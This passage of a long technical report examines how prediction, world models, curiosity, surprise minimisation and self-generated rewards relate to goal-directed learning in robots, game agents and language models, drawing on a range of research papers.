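The two systems differ in too many ways to credit the improvement to planning alone. Planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes per movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never completed the pick-and-place tasks. The study also doesn't compare the system with the people who operated the arm, so it can't show whether the system outperformed them.

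In the comparison with Cosmos, the planner looked only one movement ahead. It could complete the pick-and-place tasks because a person provided three photographs of the object, first in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The program switched to the second photograph after 4 steps and to the third after another 10. The person therefore supplied part of the plan as well as the goal. Assran and colleagues say that doing without the intermediate photographs would require looking further ahead, which is hard because prediction errors add up and the number of possible sequences of movements grows exponentially.

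The goals of the people operating the arm affected which movements were recorded, but the network learned what follows a given movement, not which movement to choose. If the operators had been trying to knock cups over, the planner could still have used their recordings to place a cup, as long as the recordings included the necessary movements.

### Models that predict actions too

Many newer systems predict both the next state and the next action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes each task's goal with a reward and keeps it separate from the transition probabilities, which are the same for every task. The paper also points out that a single model of actions and observations can work as a policy when it predicts the action, as a transition model when it predicts the action's result, and as an inverse dynamics model when it infers the action from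 a change of state.

Suppose such a model learns from people who take two counters 80% of the time when 5 remain. If they had instead been equally skilled misère players, the model's predicted probability of taking two would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. It would still predict that taking two leaves 3, and still infer that someone took one when the count drops from 5 to 4, because the demonstrators' goal affects only its predictions of which action they will choose.

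Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built a robot controller of this kind called DreamZero. They started from a 14-billion-parameter model that generates video and trained it further on about 500 hours of recordings of people operating a two-armed robot. Given the recent camera images and a written instruction *c*, it predicts a short video of what comes next together with the robot's movements:

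$$p(\text{video},\text{actions}\mid \text{past}, c) = p(\text{video}\mid \text{past}, c)\;p(\text{actions}\mid \text{past},\text{video})$$

The instruction appears only in the first factor. The model learns what a robot's camera typically shows when someone carries out that instruction, then infers which movements would produce those images. Its training loss contains no reward, but its data are demonstrations labeled with instructions. "Zero-shot" in the title means that the robot can attempt new tasks without further training.

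When DreamZero did tasks from its training data in new places with new objects, it made 62.2% of the possible progress on average, compared with 27.4% for the best earlier system tested. On ten tasks that were not in the training data, such as untying shoelaces and ironing, it made 39.5% and the best earlier system 16.3%. The earlier systems, which predict only actions, often reached for an object and tried to grasp it whatever the instruction was. Following the instruction on a new task is some evidence of pursuit, because grasping an object regardless of the instruction would not complete the task.

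Most of DreamZero's failures began when it predicted the wrong video, which the robot then followed faithfully. The system predicts a future and carries it out rather than searching for one that satisfies the instruction, so it depends more on the demonstrators' competence than the V-JEPA 2 planner does.

A goal can also be a recording to follow. In *Adapting a World Model for Trajectory Following in a 3D Game*, Bignell, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) trained inverse dynamics models on about a year's worth of human play in the video game *Bleeding Edge*. Given a recorded route, the best model followed 73% of it before its first significant deviation, compared with 45% for a clone that saw no future frames. The agent follows the recording whether or not the recorded player was winning.

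Other systems use a goal signal during training. According to *WorldScape Policy 2.0* (2026), Cosmos Policy adapts a video model to represent values as well as actions and future states.

### Adding prediction to reward training

Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, studied language models that type commands into a computer terminal and read the output. The usual reward training gives the model 1 if its work passes a set of tests at the end and 0 if it doesn't, and adjusts only the commands. ECHO uses the same reward but also trains the model to predict the output of each command:

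$$L = L_{\text{reward}} + \lambda L_{\text{output}}$$

With the prediction loss, even a failed attempt teaches the model how the terminal responds. On the 89 tasks of TerminalBench-2.0, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 1.57% at first, 2.70% after training on reward alone and 5.17% after training on both reward and prediction. A 14-billion-parameter model went from 4.27% to 5.17% with reward alone and to 10.79% with both. Adding prediction made little difference on this benchmark for a model that had already learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations (7.64% and 7.87%).

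Reward training alone raised the smaller model's success on 100 other test tasks from 34.2% to 54.9%, but its ability to predict terminal output barely changed. A system can therefore get much better at achieving a goal without getting noticeably better at predicting what happens.

Shrivastava and colleagues also took their best 8-billion-parameter model, removed the reward, and trained it for up to 100 more steps solely on predicting the output of its own commands. Its success rate rose by 3.8 percentage points on tasks like those in its training, and by 5.2 and 10.0 points on two less familiar sets of tasks. On a fourth set, it fell by 3.9 points.

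These gains are probably overstated, because the paper reports the best result for each set during the extra training. For the three less familiar sets, the researchers also filtered the data mildly, keeping only attempts in which every command was valid. More importantly, the model had already learned what kind of result to aim for from 500 steps of reward training. Learning more about the consequences of its commands could make it better at reaching that result. The experiment doesn't show that predicting terminal output can give a goal to a model that has none.

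Putting too much weight on prediction made results worse. With λ at 0.2, four times the chosen value, training could collapse, with the model issuing commands whose output was predictable but useless.

### Why capable agents need a model

Conversely, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a transition model, whether or not its designers gave it one.

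Their agent is a policy that receives a goal along with the history so far. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* steps to complete in order, or a choice between such sequences. The agent need not be perfect, but for every goal its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate every transition probability *P* with an error of at most

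$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition that happens half the time, an agent that is optimal on goals of 51 steps reveals the probability to within 0.1. So does an agent that is only half as successful as the best one on goals of 101 steps.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two goals that it can't achieve together. Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp 30% of the time. An observer asks the agent to commit in advance to getting either at most *k* lights in ten presses or more than *k*. A good agent chooses "more than" when *k* is 2 and "at most" when *k* is 3, because those are the likelier outcomes. The observer can infer from where the agent switches that the probability is about 30%, and more presses give a finer estimate.

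Richens and colleagues also prove that this fails for an agent that is good only at goals one step ahead, because its choices don't give enough information to work out the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main theorem to less general agents and to agents that can't see the whole state.

Richens and colleagues relate a transition model, a goal and a policy. Planning derives the policy from the model and the goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from the policy and the model, and their theorem derives the model from the policy and the goal. A transition model by itself is compatible with every goal, so the theorem doesn't show that a system with a transition model must also have a goal.

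The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent with only one goal. For example, the player with the printed table of moves plays perfectly but can't predict anything. The agents the theorem covers have no fixed goal, because their environment has no reward and they receive a new goal each time. They must be as capable of losing a game on request as of winning it.

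## Agents driven only by their own prediction errors

The agents in the last section had no fixed goal and needed someone to give them one. An agent can also generate an intrinsic reward, which is computed from its own predictions or knowledge, with no score from the task. Jin and colleagues' program, which rewarded itself for reaching one state after another, was a simple case. Some agents are built to seek out whatever they predict badly, and others to avoid it. Both kinds sometimes play well without receiving a score, so they look like counterexamples to the claim that a learner needs information about winning.

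### Seeking surprise

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, rewarded an agent for failing to predict the results of its own actions. The agent trains a transition model while it plays, and after each action it receives

$$r = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s') - \phi(s') \rVert^2$$

Here *s′* is the state that followed, φ(*s′*) is a list of numbers describing it (its features), φ̂(*s′*) is the model's prediction of that list, and η sets the scale. The model trains to reduce the same error that the agent seeks. Once the agent has learned what happens in a place, that place stops giving reward, and the agent has to go somewhere else.

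The choice of features matters a great deal. If they are the pixels on the screen, an agent watching leaves in a breeze will collect rewards forever, because it can't predict where each leaf will be. Pathak and colleagues wanted features that cover what the agent controls and what can affect it, but not the leaves. They trained an inverse dynamics model to infer the agent's action from two successive screens, and used the features it learned. The leaves don't help with this inference, so training doesn't push the model to represent them. To test this, they filled 40% of the screen with random noise in a maze from the game *Doom*, where the agent also earned a reward for reaching a goal. Their agent still learned to reach the goal, while one that predicted raw pixels did much worse.

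In *Super Mario Bros.*, the agent received no reward except its own prediction errors. It learned to get through more than 30% of the first level, dodging and killing enemies. It could not get past a pit 38% of the way through, where the jump requires 15 to 20 key presses in a particular order. An agent that always falls in never sees anything beyond the pit, so it gets no reward that would teach it to cross.

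Another result shows how curiosity differs from wanting to finish a level. An agent trained on Level 1 covered an average distance of 319 when Pathak and colleagues first put it in Level 3. After more curiosity training on Level 3, it covered only 98. It kept reaching a point it couldn't get past, and it already predicted everything before that point well. With almost no reward left, its policy decayed, which Pathak and colleagues compare to boredom. An agent rewarded for finishing the level would still have had reward to gain by getting past that point.

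### Fifty-four environments without a score

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tried the same kind of reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They withheld the score and the usual signal that a game has ended, so the agent saw death only as another change of screen. They withheld the end-of-game signal because it can reveal the goal. In the Atari game Breakout, for example, a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough to produce a high score.

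Agents using the features of Pathak and colleagues scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents using features from a network with fixed random weights did so in 70%. (The appendix gives 71% and 67% for most of the training period.) Random play is easy to beat, but in some games the curious agents scored about as well as agents trained on the score.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Each hit earns a point and leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. An agent rewarded for its prediction errors therefore has a reason to hit bricks and stay alive. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the new areas lie further on, and dying sends the player back to the start. The agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses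 after much longer training than in the 2017 experiment, with 2,048 copies of the game running at once.

Burda and colleagues suggest that this works because game designers lead players through a game by showing them new things. If so, the information about winning came from the designers, who built games in which playing well and seeing something new usually go together.

Pong shows that an agent can learn to play skilfully without trying to win. When one curious agent controlled both paddles, it learned to control the ball so well that its long rallies broke the Atari emulator, but a long rally brings neither player closer to winning. Against the game's built-in opponent, the agent also "tried to prolong the game rather than win", according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*. This is the clearest evidence in the study about whether curious agents pursue winning,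 since winning was possible and the agent had the skill to keep returning the ball. In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random play.

The score can sometimes influence a curious agent because it is displayed on the screen. In Bowling, a curious agent outscored agents trained on a simplified version of the score. OpenAI thinks it was attracted to the scoreboard, which flashes unpredictably after a strike. If the scoreboard had flashed after a gutter ball instead, the agent would presumably have favoured gutter balls.

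In *Intrinsic Reward Driven Imitation Learning via Generative Model* (2020), Yu, Lyu and Tsang combined curiosity with a demonstration. They recorded a player in each of six Atari games until it lost its first life, trained a network on the recording to predict the next state, and rewarded a new agent for that network's errors. The new agent outscored the player's complete game in all six games and scored up to five times as much as the recording. They attribute this to the combination of the player's intentions and the urge to explore.

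Here too, a learner surpassed its demonstrator without a score or a ranking. But its reward is high where the network predicts badly, often in parts of the game that the short recording never reached. In these games, those parts may well be where the points are, as in Breakout, one of the six. So the result doesn't show that the method identified what the player wanted.

### The agent that watches static

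Surprise is a poor guide to novelty when the world is random. If an agent's reward is the surprisal of what it sees, −log *p*, then even an agent with a perfect transition model receives an average reward equal to the entropy of the next state. Watching a fair coin gives it one bit of reward per toss, however many tosses it has already seen. Watching static on a television would give it far more. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

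Burda and colleagues placed agents in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal, while those that also had a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and an action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal when trained for long enough. Features that ignore changes the agent doesn't cause, such as moving leaves, help less here because the agent's own action changes the channel.

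According to OpenAI, an agent may predict badly because a situation is new to it, because the outcome is random, or because the model lacks the information or capacity to predict it. Only the first cause indicates novelty, so in random network distillation the agent instead predicts the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network that takes the new screen as input. That output is not random, and a second network of the same design can learn it, so the error falls as a screen becomes familiar.

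Agents trained with both this bonus and the game's score averaged about 10,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, where the average human score is 4,700 and an earlier well-known program had scored nothing. The method makes curiosity a better way to find rewards, but it doesn't determine which new things are worth finding. In this experiment, the agents learned that from the score.

### Avoiding surprise

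Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reversed the drive. Their agent keeps a running model *p*<sub>θ</sub> of the states it has seen in the current episode and receives

$$r(s) = \log p_\theta(s)$$

so a familiar state pays more than a strange one. Maximising the total pushes down an upper bound on the entropy of the states that the agent visits. In other words, it tries to keep its life within a narrow range.

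Suppose the model treats each cell of a Tetris board separately, and one cell has been empty in nine of the last ten boards. Leaving it empty gives a reward of log 0.9, or about −0.1, and filling it gives log 0.1, or about −2.3. New pieces keep falling, so the agent can only keep the board as it was by completing rows, which makes them disappear.

After 3,000 rounds of training, the Tetris agent played almost perfectly and no longer died, matching an agent trained with a penalty for dying. In two games based on *Doom*, agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it. Curious agents did badly in the same environments. In Tetris, they piled up ever more varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing them, and in the cliff task, the humanoid jumped off.

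Berseth and colleagues chose these environments because they are unstable: disruptive things happen whatever the agent does. They measured instability by comparing the variety of states under random play with the variety each drive produces, and from the result they expected their agent to do poorly on most Atari games. The successes therefore don't come from a random sample of games. In Tetris and on the cliff, disorder accompanies failure, much as novelty accompanies success in Mario.

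The agent can accept some surprise now to avoid more later. In a haunted house where enemies chase it, the best policy is to search for the doors to a safe room, even though their positions change in every episode. Avoiding surprise was not enough for the agent to discover this policy, and it did so only after the researchers added a bonus for exploring.

Berseth and colleagues also gave the agent a different target without changing its reward formula. They started *p*<sub>θ</sub> with pictures of the Tetris board a user wanted, such as a checkerboard. The agent then placed its blocks to resemble the picture, because that was what it expected to see.

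### The dark room

The standard objection to surprise minimisation is that an agent could achieve it by sitting in a dark room forever. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a recent version by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that perception and action must have some further point because such a life has limited appeal.

*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) compares agents that seek surprise with agents that avoid it. In a maze where nothing moves, the surprise seeker explored and reached the goal, while the surprise avoider learned to stand still. In a field of randomly moving butterflies, the surprise avoider caught the butterflies, because each catch made the scene more predictable, and the surprise seeker left them alone.

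To avoid choosing a drive by hand, Hugessen and colleagues had the program choose one at the start of each episode. It learns to favour the drive that moves the entropy *H* of the states it visits furthest from that of a random agent:

$$f = \left|\frac{H - H_{\text{random}}}{H_{\text{random}}}\right|$$

The idea is that an agent that greatly changes the entropy, or disorder, of its world must have some control over that world. In the maze, entropy had more room to rise than to fall, so the agent explored and consistently found the goal. It made this choice without using a score. But a large change in entropy is a good sign only in games where controlling entropy helps the player win.

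### The reply from active inference

In active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, organisms perceive and act to keep their observations unsurprising, meaning close to what their model of the world predicts. Surprise is usually too hard to compute, so the theory uses free energy, which is never smaller than surprise and is easier to reduce. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) describes two kinds of free energy. An agent reduces variational free energy to make its model fit what it observes, and it chooses actions that reduce expected free energy, which brings about the outcomes it prefers.

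Defenders of the theory say that the dark room objection misunderstands "surprise". *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes *H*[*S*], the entropy of the states an agent visits, from *H*[*S*|*m*], its surprise given a particular model *m*. The model includes innate or learned expectations, such as not being starved of sugar or water. A person would find a long stay in a dark room very surprising relative to what people expect of their lives, and would try to leave. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might be quite comfortable there.

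The reply works, but it works by putting the goal into the expectations. Suppose an agent in the heap game expects, with probability 0.9, to take the last counter. Taking it has a surprise of −log 0.9, or 0.1, and leaving it to the opponent has a surprise of 2.3. An agent that minimises its average surprise will try to take the last counter every time, exactly as it would if somebody paid it 2.2 more for doing so. Swap the two probabilities and it will play misère. More generally, if the expected probability of each outcome is proportional to the exponential of its reward, then

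$$-\log p(o) = -r(o) + \text{constant}$$

and minimising the one on average is the same as maximising the other.

*The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) argues that active inference differs from reward seeking because it treats rewards as sensory states that the agent aims to visit often, not as signals that attract it. The difference is real in some versions of the theory, where the agent tries to match the expected frequencies. If it expected to take the last counter in nine games out of ten, it would aim for that rate rather than try to win every game. But this target would still come from outside the transitions.

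*Deriving time-averaged active inference from control principles* (2022) notes that using action to minimise free energy raises the question of how to put a desirable course of events into the model. *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025) gives the agent a set of preferred observations, *C*, and describes the search for policies expected to produce them as central to the theory. In this report's terms, *C* is a goal signal.

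The agent could instead learn its expectations from experience. If it learned them from the records of winners, whoever chose those records would have given it the goal of winning. An agent that learned only from its own games, and had always lost, would be surprised to win. Animals avoid this problem because natural selection has already shaped some of their expectations according to what helped their ancestors survive and reproduce.

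### What remains without a reward

In an online discussion of Sutton's interview, one commenter made a stronger claim for active inference. He wrote that if you drop the reward term and only minimise prediction error, you still get intelligent systems that learn powerful abstractions and a generative model of the world.

This is largely right for a system that learns from fixed records, as the video network behind V-JEPA 2 shows. It is much less clear for a system that can act. Such a system can reduce its prediction errors by learning more or by going where there is little to predict, and the agent that stood still in the maze did the latter. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* also distinguishes active inference with preferences from active inference without them, where the best an agent can do is form accurate beliefs.

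An agent with an intrinsic reward acts to change what it sees, so Sutton's objection that a predictor doesn't influence what it predicts doesn't apply. When Patel asked what reward a general agent should have, Sutton said the reward function is arbitrary. He would include a component for increasing the agent's understanding of its environment, which he called an intrinsic motivation.

That seems the right way to classify these agents. A curiosity reward marks some outcomes as better than others, so it is a goal signal, and temporal-difference learning works with it as well as with any other reward. It gives the agent better and worse moves. The mistake would be to call it a signal about winning. (Some methods for language models reward a model's confidence in its own answers, and the next section asks the same question about them.)

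### A game that both drives lose

The heap game shows the gap between seeking surprise and pursuing winning. Suppose that a curious agent knows the rules perfectly, plays one game against an opponent who moves at random, and is rewarded with the surprisal of each reply. A reply is worth one bit if the opponent can take either one or two counters, and nothing if the move is forced. With 5 counters left, taking two leaves 3, so the agent gets one bit from the reply but can't give the opponent another free choice afterward. Taking one leaves 4, so the agent also gets one bit from the reply, and half the time the heap is then at 3, where taking one more gives the opponent another free choice. Taking one is therefore worth 1.5 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for taking two.

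The agent takes one under both sets of rules. This is the right move under misère play and the wrong one under normal play.

The surprise avoider also fails in a second game. The player enters one of three rooms and stays for 100 turns, watching a screen that never shows the result.

| Room | What the screen shows | Surprise per turn | Which drive chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Always the same | 0 bits | Avoiding surprise |
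| Coin | Heads or tails at random | 1 bit | Neither |
| Pictures | One of eight pictures at random | 3 bits | Seeking surprise |

If the rules award the win to whoever chooses the coin room, an agent with either drive loses every time, however well it learns to predict the screens. Hugessen and colleagues' program also loses, because it can only choose between the two drives. Random network distillation would stop the pictures from attracting the agent indefinitely, but it would give the agent no reason to prefer the coin once all three rooms were familiar. Moving the win to the blank room or the picture room would make one of the agents look skilled, even though its training and behaviour had not changed.

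## Language models that improve without outside scores

Researchers have also trained language models using rewards based on the models' own predictions. They rewarded consistent or confident responses without checking whether the answers were correct, and some of the models became much better at mathematics. The significance of these gains depends on how much the models could already do.

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. The companies that build today's frontier systems start with a base model and then train it with rewards, such as rewards for correct answers and working programs. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) names DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 as examples. The mathematical results of frontier systems therefore don't show what prediction alone can do. Comparing a base model with a reward-trained version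 of the same model is a better guide.

### What a base model can do in many attempts

The usual measure is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. In practice, researchers draw *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of *k* would include at least one of them:

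$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to mathematics, programming and visual problems. The reward-trained models were far ahead with one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the models they had been trained from caught up and usually overtook them.

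In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH. They tested it on 821 other problems from the collection and on MATH500, an easier set.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
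| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate on single attempts at the Omni-MATH problems, but the share it could solve in 256 attempts fell by five percentage points. The pattern is less clear on MATH500, where the model trained for 150 steps did slightly better than its base model even with 256 attempts.

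Training can raise a model's average success rate while leaving it unable to solve some problems it could solve before. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average success on one attempt rises from 6% to 45%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both and the trained model solves only one.

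GRPO, the training method in this experiment, samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that question. With the eight answers per question used here, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts learns from a question less than 1% of the time. Yue and colleagues contrast this with Go, where programs have improved from random play without an obvious limit. There are so many more possible texts that a language model has to rely on its earlier training to find answers worth rewarding.

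Lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read a base model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and for 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution used correct reasoning. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23, including all 19 that the reward-trained model solved.

However, pass@256 gives full marks if at least one of 256 answers is right, and someone has to use an answer key to find it. That selection is a goal signal, so a high score shows that the model can produce correct answers, not that it steers towards them.

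### Whether reward training adds anything new

Yue and colleagues did find that training a model to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, improved it at every number of attempts. In this comparison, imitation added abilities while reward training mostly drew out existing ones, which is nearly the reverse of what Sutton's argument suggests. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned from rewards, so its demonstrations carried information about which reasoning works.

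ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning, argued that longer training extends the range of problems a model can solve. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, also cites 2025 work in which reward-trained models produced solutions that their base models did not. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training with a curriculum, in which the choice of problems changes as the model learns.

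*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) partly supports both views. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. The base model solved each one within 64 attempts. Short training mostly taught the model to set out its answers properly, while longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. Training can draw out a competence, by making a model do reliably what it already does occasionally, or create one, by enabling it to do something it could not do before. Pass@*k* can't cleanly separate the two. The model in the earlier example, which gets each step of a 20-step proof right half the time, will almost certainly fail in all 256 attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it completes the proof 36% of the time. The pass@256 test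 would count this as a new ability, although the model could already do each step half the time.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which researchers taught some models to solve problems only by reasoning forward, others only by reasoning backward, and others by either method. Reward training let the single-method models extend their skill from problems of two to five steps to problems of six to nine steps. Their accuracy then levelled off at about 60% for forward reasoning and 50% for backward reasoning, because they had no other method to switch to and the rewards did not produce one. Models that had seen both methods kept improving by learning when to use each.

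### Sharpening whole answers

If reward training mostly makes good answers more frequent, a different way of sampling from the base model might do the same. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this without any further training. They draw each complete answer *x* with probability proportional to

$$p(x)^\alpha$$

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the base model gives to the whole answer and α is greater than 1. This makes likely answers even more likely.

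It isn't the same as lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose that an answer can begin in two ways. The first opening leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and the second leads to six answers with probability 0.1 each. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives the first opening a share of

$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2 + 6\times 0.1^2} = \frac{0.16}{0.22} \approx 73\%$$

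At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probability of each opening instead, and the first opening gets

$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2 + 0.6^2} = \frac{0.16}{0.52} \approx 31\%$$

The base model chooses the first opening 40% of the time, so lowering the temperature makes that opening less common, even though it leads to the most likely answer. A model that always took the most likely token would never find that answer. Sharpening the probabilities of whole answers takes into account where each opening leads.

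Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the sharpened distribution. The program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far, and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps either the old or the new version, with odds that depend on their sharpened probabilities and on how likely the program was to propose each. It makes ten such rewrites before adding the next block. On average, answering a MATH500 problem this way takes almost nine times as many tokens as normal.

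The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics. The reward training used mathematics problems, so it did not cover programming or science.

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpening whole answers | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
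| Reward training | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

In mathematics, low temperature alone closes two-thirds of the gap between ordinary sampling and reward training, and sharpening whole answers closes most of the rest. Karan and Du also report that sharpening has a much larger advantage over reward training with another model, Phi-3.5-mini. That comparison is less convincing because reward training had lowered the model's programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

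The method has done less well on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied it to a 4-billion-parameter base model. With the method, the model scored 13.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 13.3% when it always took its most likely token. On problems from the previous three years, it scored 10.0%, compared with 11.1%. More of its answers ended in repetition or never reached a result.

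Later work has reduced the computation required. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and does at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) save computation by concentrating on the few points in an answer where the model's prediction is uncertain, since the sharpened distribution differs from the original mainly there.

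Nobody scores answers during sampling. The information about correctness comes from the training text, because people who write out mathematics are usually trying to get it right. Sharpening also amplifies a mistake if the model gives it the highest probability, just as a low temperature amplifies a blunder that most chess players make. Karan and Du chose α = 4 because it gave the best accuracy, but any value above 2 worked about as well.

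### Why a model can learn from its own answers

A model can't gain new information by training on its own output, but Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* how it can still improve. A model can easily calculate how likely it considers a given answer, whereas finding its most likely answer may require searching an enormous number of texts. It may therefore contain "hidden knowledge" that ordinary sampling rarely reveals.

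They define sharpening as moving a model towards answers that it rates highly by some measure of its own certainty. The measure that they analyse is the logarithm of the base model's probability for the whole answer. One of their methods draws many answers to each question, keeps the most likely one, and trains the model to imitate it. Another uses that measure as a reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. The ideal result of the second method is

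$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With β = 1/3 the exponent is 4, which gives the same distribution that Karan and Du try to sample from. This kind of training builds the sharpening into the weights, so the model no longer needs the extra computation for every answer.

The first method works only if the base model produces good answers often enough. If it gives its most likely answer only once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 50 will contain that answer about 5% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that a more elaborate form of the second method can avoid this limit by deliberately exploring unlikely answers. But searching won't help if the model's most likely answers are wrong. In their experiments, those answers were often right, and choosing the most likely of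 50 answers often beat taking the most likely token at each step, across seven models and six tasks.

### Rewarding agreement and confidence

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets rewards by a vote among the model's own answers. The model writes 64 answers to each question. The most common final answer becomes the label, and answers that match it get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. The researchers trained the model on the test questions, but without the correct answers.

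Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH500. Its score on the science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from another family, rose from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME, while Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero.

Zuo and colleagues emphasise that models can become more accurate than their own initial majority vote. This would be impossible if training only taught the model to give its original majority answer to each question. They point out that the votes improve as the model does, so later labels are better than the first ones.

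Learning can also carry over from one question to another, even when the label is wrong. He et al. trained a model on six problems, one at a time, rewarding confidence even though its most confident answers were mostly wrong. The model's answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. The training can't have taught it the solutions, so it probably strengthened a general tendency to follow the more confident line of reasoning, which happened to be correct on those two problems.

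Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward confidence itself, in a method called Intuitor. At each token they measure how far the model's probabilities *p* are from giving all |*V*| tokens in its vocabulary the same probability:

$$\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p) = -\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{j}\log\big(|V|\,p_j\big)$$

The reward is the average over the answer. If there were only two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would give 0, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would give 0.51.

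They trained a 3-billion-parameter base model on 7,500 mathematics problems, once with this reward and once with rewards for correct answers.

| Test | Base model | Rewards for correct answers | Rewards for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| Writing programs (LiveCodeBench) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
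| Predicting program output (CRUXEval) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

Rewarding confidence did nearly as well in mathematics and better in programming. A 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on school mathematics. It can't have learned that much mathematics from its own confidence. At first it often wrote repetitive nonsense, which hid an ability it already had, and the training brought that ability out.

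Neither reward adds any information about the truth to what is already in the model. Rewarding the heap-game clone for choosing its own majority move would make it always take 2 counters from a heap of 5, even under misère play.

### Rewards decided by a coin

In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that random rewards could also help. According to the 2026 review *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH500 when the rewards were random and 29.1 points when they were correct. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and the benefit mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

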